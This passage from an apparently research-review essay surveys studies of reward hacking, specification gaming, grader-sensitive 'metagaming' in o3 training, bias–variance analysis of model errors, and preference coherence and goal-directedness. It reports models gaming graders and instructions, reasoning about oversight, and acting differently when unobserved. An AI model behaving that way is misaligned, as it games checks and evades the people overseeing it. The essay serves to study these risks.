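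Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of hackable coding tasks without telling them about hacks in advance. Both models learned to hack and tried to hack in some unfamiliar settings. Their misalignment scores stayed near zero on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples can misalign both models, so they are not immune.

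Part of the difference may depend on whether a model already associates reward hacking with malice. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking could teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. Wang and colleagues, who found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, report a result that fits a weaker version of this idea. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but the feature became more active and the model did worse on three narrower tests.

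The two open studies also point to opposite effects of training on a wider variety of hacks. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised the three hacks, and that many different hacks would force a model to learn a general drive for reward and become more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov used many more hacks and saw less misalignment. They think variety may instead teach a model a set of separate tricks. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and use of documents, so settling the question would require an experiment that varies only the number of hacks.

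### Reasoning training and specification gaming

Specification gaming is close to reward hacking, but the term also covers models that exploit a flawed instruction or score after training has ended. For example, a customer service model might send a satisfaction survey only to friendly customers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures this behaviour in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. It compares four pairs of open models, where each pair is a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

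The later model in every pair gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest for a model that had learned from other models' written reasoning before reinforcement learning. The average increase was 301% across coding settings and 43% across the others. Coding tasks are common in this kind of training, so the pattern suggests that models game instructions most on tasks similar to those where they learned to do it.

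Some of the increase reflects skill, because the earlier models often got stuck in the more complicated settings and never reached the point where they could cheat. The comparison also has only two points per pair, so it can't show whether gaming rises steadily, jumps or peaks during training, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open. It does extend the trend beyond OpenAI's models, although it measures behaviour and not sensitivity to beliefs about a grader.

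### What later training changed

After the run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, OpenAI gave o3 safety training and released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the run's last checkpoint with the released model on several alignment tests. The table shows the share of transcripts with metagaming and with misaligned actions.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
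|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Questions where a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Reports to a regulator | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Only the last row looks like a success. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may still think about oversight without writing it down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. The outcome in the middle row was rare in their tests, but it shows that safety training does not reliably remove such reasoning. They also saw reasoning about the reward process increase when safety-trained models received more capability training, though they have not studied this closely.

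Nobody has yet run the contrastive test on the released o3, so it is unknown how much of the growing gap remains. The original gpt-oss-120b, also a released model, has a gap of 33 points, which shows that some sensitivity to the grader can remain after a developer finishes training.

### From sensitivity to a stable goal

One could extrapolate from these results that more training produces more reward-seeking until reward becomes the model's stable goal. The evidence that more training produces more reward-seeking comes mainly from four checkpoints of one run. The model's capabilities and its use of the documents also changed with the length of training, and no one has repeated the run with another seed. Other work offers some support, but it concerns awareness of graders, which can grow without reward-seeking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in more recent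 runs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew while Claude Fable 5 was training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

It is harder to show that this sensitivity reflects a goal. The contrastive test resembles the experiment in which psychologists move the water in a rat's maze. A fixed habit of using double quotes would not change with the model's belief about who wants them, so a large gap is evidence against habit. But choosing a quotation mark requires no planning and involves no obstacles. When Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover what a new environment rewarded, they often tried one idea and stopped, even where a little searching would have brought more reward. A model with a strong general drive for reward should have kept looking. Their models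 seemed to follow reward mainly when it was obvious and easy to reach, although weak skills or too little training could also explain the lack of effort. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not as a general trait.

Even if this sensitivity appeared everywhere, it would not show what the model's goal is. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake (a terminal motive), or seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself (an instrumental motive). Both motives produce the same gap, because under oversight both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

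In the o3 run, the gap trended upwards as training went on and showed no sign of falling. The evidence therefore favours an effect that grows with length of training over one confined to a middle range, though a later fall remains possible. The promise test also shows that the resulting conduct can change easily. The late checkpoint's sensitivity to the grader may have been firmly in place, but its honesty depended on a belief, and about 20 million tokens of invented documents could reverse that belief.

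## Model size and length of reasoning: whether errors look like pursuit of a wrong goal

A model that seeks its grader's approval should make the same kind of mistake whenever the grader and the user want different things, while a model without a stable goal should go wrong in a different way each time. Researchers can look for this difference by asking a model the same question many times and splitting its error into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next.

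### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three imaginary models answer it four times each. The squared bias is the squared distance between a model's average answer and 10. The variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. The sum of the two is the average squared error.

| Four answers | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
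|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 11, 13, 15, 17 | 16 | 5 | 24% |

A capable agent with a wrong goal should resemble the first model. The CoinRun agent repeats its error because it is skilled enough to reach the right-hand end of the level from almost anywhere.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines "error incoherence" as the share of error due to variance. This differs from the sense of coherence in which choices fit one ranking of outcomes. For multiple-choice questions, the paper splits error into bias and variance with a method designed for probabilities, and two other versions of the split gave similar results.

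### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about AI safety. They attempted each question at least 30 times. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

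Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. To check whether this was only because harder questions usually require more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

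This comparison rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but the length of reasoning was still set by the model. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of inconsistency.

Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on general knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model tested, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or slightly more so on the hardest ones. The trend for the hardest questions is noisy, and Llama 3, one of the two other model families tested, did not show it on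 general knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted inconsistency better than model size did.

### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Released models of different sizes may also differ in their training, so Hägele and colleagues trained their own transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a simple optimiser. The optimiser moved in fixed-length steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times more sharply in some directions than in others. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The transformers learned to predict the next step from the current position, with all numbers written as digits. All the transformers trained on the same kind of data for about 65,000 updates.

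Each transformer then generated its own descent, running for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The squared bias depends on how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the bowl, and the variance on how widely the end points scatter. Larger transformers ended closer to the bottom. Hägele and colleagues report that bias fell "much faster" than variance as size increased, so the total error shrank and variance made up more of it.

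Suppose, for example, that a small network has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and that each tenfold increase in size divides the squared bias by ten and halves the variance. Both fall as the network grows, but squared bias falls faster, so variance's share of the error rises from 20% in the small network to 56% in one ten times larger and 86% in one a hundred times larger.

The inconsistency also grew with every step along the path. Small transformers followed the optimiser's path for a while and then stalled, whereas larger ones followed it for longer. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

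This conclusion depends on what the experiment counts as variance. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the same starting point always led to the same end point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points. If a transformer always stopped one unit short of the bottom and approached it from all sides, its end points would form a shell around the bottom, and their average would be the bottom. The calculation would then attribute the error entirely to variance, even though the error is perfectly regular.

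The experiment also had no proxy goal, because the bowl had one lowest point and no other target fitted the training paths equally well. The bias of the small transformers reflects a lack of skill, unlike the error of a CoinRun agent that can reach the coin but runs past it. The result is evidence about how accuracy improves with size when the objective is clear, but it is little evidence about which objective a network learns when several fit the training data.

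### Preferences that become more consistent

Other evidence suggests that larger models are more coherent in the usual sense. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each choice, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a score μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that

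P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns any number into a probability. This is close to the method that Brown and Young used for their maze agents.

The scores predicted new choices better in more capable models. These models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

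The models in these experiments only state their preferences, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the task they chose. Preference cycles again became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose. More capable models were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

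### Choices that do not fit together

A set of scores can fit one list of outcomes but fail when the outcomes change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers protecting 100 hectares of forest to opening a museum, it should also prefer protecting 1,000 hectares to opening the museum. The researchers compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether the model chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

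Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-version series passed. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could recognise the right order. The pass rate did not rise steadily with model size, as the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
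|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. But in GLM-4.5, an open model, turning reasoning on lowered the share from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is strict, because one small dip in a series counts as a failure. Most series still rose overall, and a model's choices usually depended on which version it saw. The test can also be too lenient. A model that always chooses the forest, however small the area, passes because its choices never move in the wrong direction. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, had notably flat series. The results are evidence against a fully consistent ranking, but they are compatible with roughly ordered preferences that become less random as models become more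 capable.

A model that ranks outcomes consistently also may not be motivated to do better work for the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference scores for seven models, and the scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

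The models could have done better, since simply telling them to try hard produced the preferred work in 76.8% of comparisons. The promised outcome could also affect their work. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. But this harmful outcome was the same for all models, and their training had probably taught them to avoid outcomes of that kind. The outcomes that each model ranked highly in the choice test had no detectable effect as incentives.

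### Goal-directedness and unused skill

A more direct test is to give a model a goal and see how much of its ability it uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(result with full use of skills − random result)

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings vary slightly each time. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

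To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers tested the skills separately and simulated a model that used all of them fully. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of this estimate, especially when the task required gathering information. The models measured a block's height more often when estimating it was the whole task than when it was one step in building a tower. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance alone, so the measure captures something besides skill. But combining several skills may itself be a skill, and a model that lacks it would look unmotivated.

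Arghal and colleagues compared an agent's behaviour with its internal map of its surroundings. The agent, a language model with 20 billion weights, had to reach a goal square in a grid it could see in full. In larger grids and grids with more walls, it made more mistakes and its choices varied more between attempts. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a fixed habit such as moving up and left.

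When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. One agent can therefore show both growing variance on hard tasks and a systematic tendency to move towards the wrong object.

Probes recovered a map from the agent's internal activity, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. After the agent reasoned about a move, its activity held less of this map and more about the next move. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map, which suggests that some wrong moves were sensible attempts to reach the goal using inaccurate positions. An observer who saw only the moves would count these errors as failures to pursue the goal.

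### Why these findings are compatible

A chess player can have consistent preferences, make errors that are mostly variance, and have a goal-directedness score below 1, all at the same time. Such a player always prefers a win to a draw, blunders differently in every game, and thinks less carefully than they could.

The methods also treat inconsistency differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for single-letter answers and combined repeated answers to each choice, which averages out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance but not bias.

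Models appeared to make more consistent choices when Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were much less consistent in attempts where a model happened to reason for longer than usual. The comparisons differ, because switching reasoning on is closer to raising the reasoning budget, which slightly reduced inconsistency in most of the models Hägele and colleagues tested.

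### Why variance does not rule out a goal

A model's errors can be mostly variance even when it makes very few of them. A model that fails once in a million attempts, each time differently, has an error incoherence close to 100% even though its behaviour is almost perfectly consistent. After criticism of the paper's first summary, Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, stressed that the measure is separate from how total error changes with capability. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer has an error incoherence of zero, even though it has no goal.

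The split also depends on what the researchers record. In the software task, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If an attempt passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share of error due to variance is p. A test that fails in all 30 attempts counts as pure bias, even if the code broke for 30 unrelated reasons. Conversely, a model that deliberately sabotaged a different part of the program each time would produce variance in the test results while pursuing one aim.

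Some goals require varied actions. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a thief who wants to avoid capture should not take the same route every night. Variance in the final outcome is therefore better evidence against a goal than variance in the steps towards it.

If a model acts on a goal only when it believes nobody is watching, that goal would not appear as bias in a test the model recognises. Hägele and colleagues accept that their framework needs a well-defined right answer and is limited in measuring hidden or open-ended goals. They also say that bias can arise because a model misses its training objective or because that objective differs from what the designers wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, but expect it to dominate where the training objective is badly specified. The growing sensitivity to the grader in the o3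 run may be bias of this second kind, because training rewards it.

When these models failed on long, hard tasks with clear right answers, they usually did not fail in one consistent way. This is evidence only against a strong, openly pursued wrong goal in those tasks.

### Size is not training pressure

A network's size does not determine how large its training updates are, how many it receives or how varied its data are. The optimiser experiment varied size but kept these settings the same or nearly the same, so it cannot show the effect of changing them. Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on a knowledge test. More weights, longer training or better data can all raise these scores, so the trend they found may partly be an effect of training.

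Developers also train some models directly to be consistent. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that teach a model to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may have a similar effect, which could explain why GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4. The rise and fall across the three sizes looks like a band, but three models are too few to establish one, and they probably differ in more than size.

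An experimenter could still use these methods to study training pressure. They could save checkpoints of a single 5-million-weight transformer, measure whether bias also falls before variance as training continues, and repeat the runs at several learning rates. They could also introduce a proxy goal by adding a second low point to the bowl, one that most of the training paths do not distinguish from the first. If the network learned to head for the wrong point, its bias should stay high while its variance fell.
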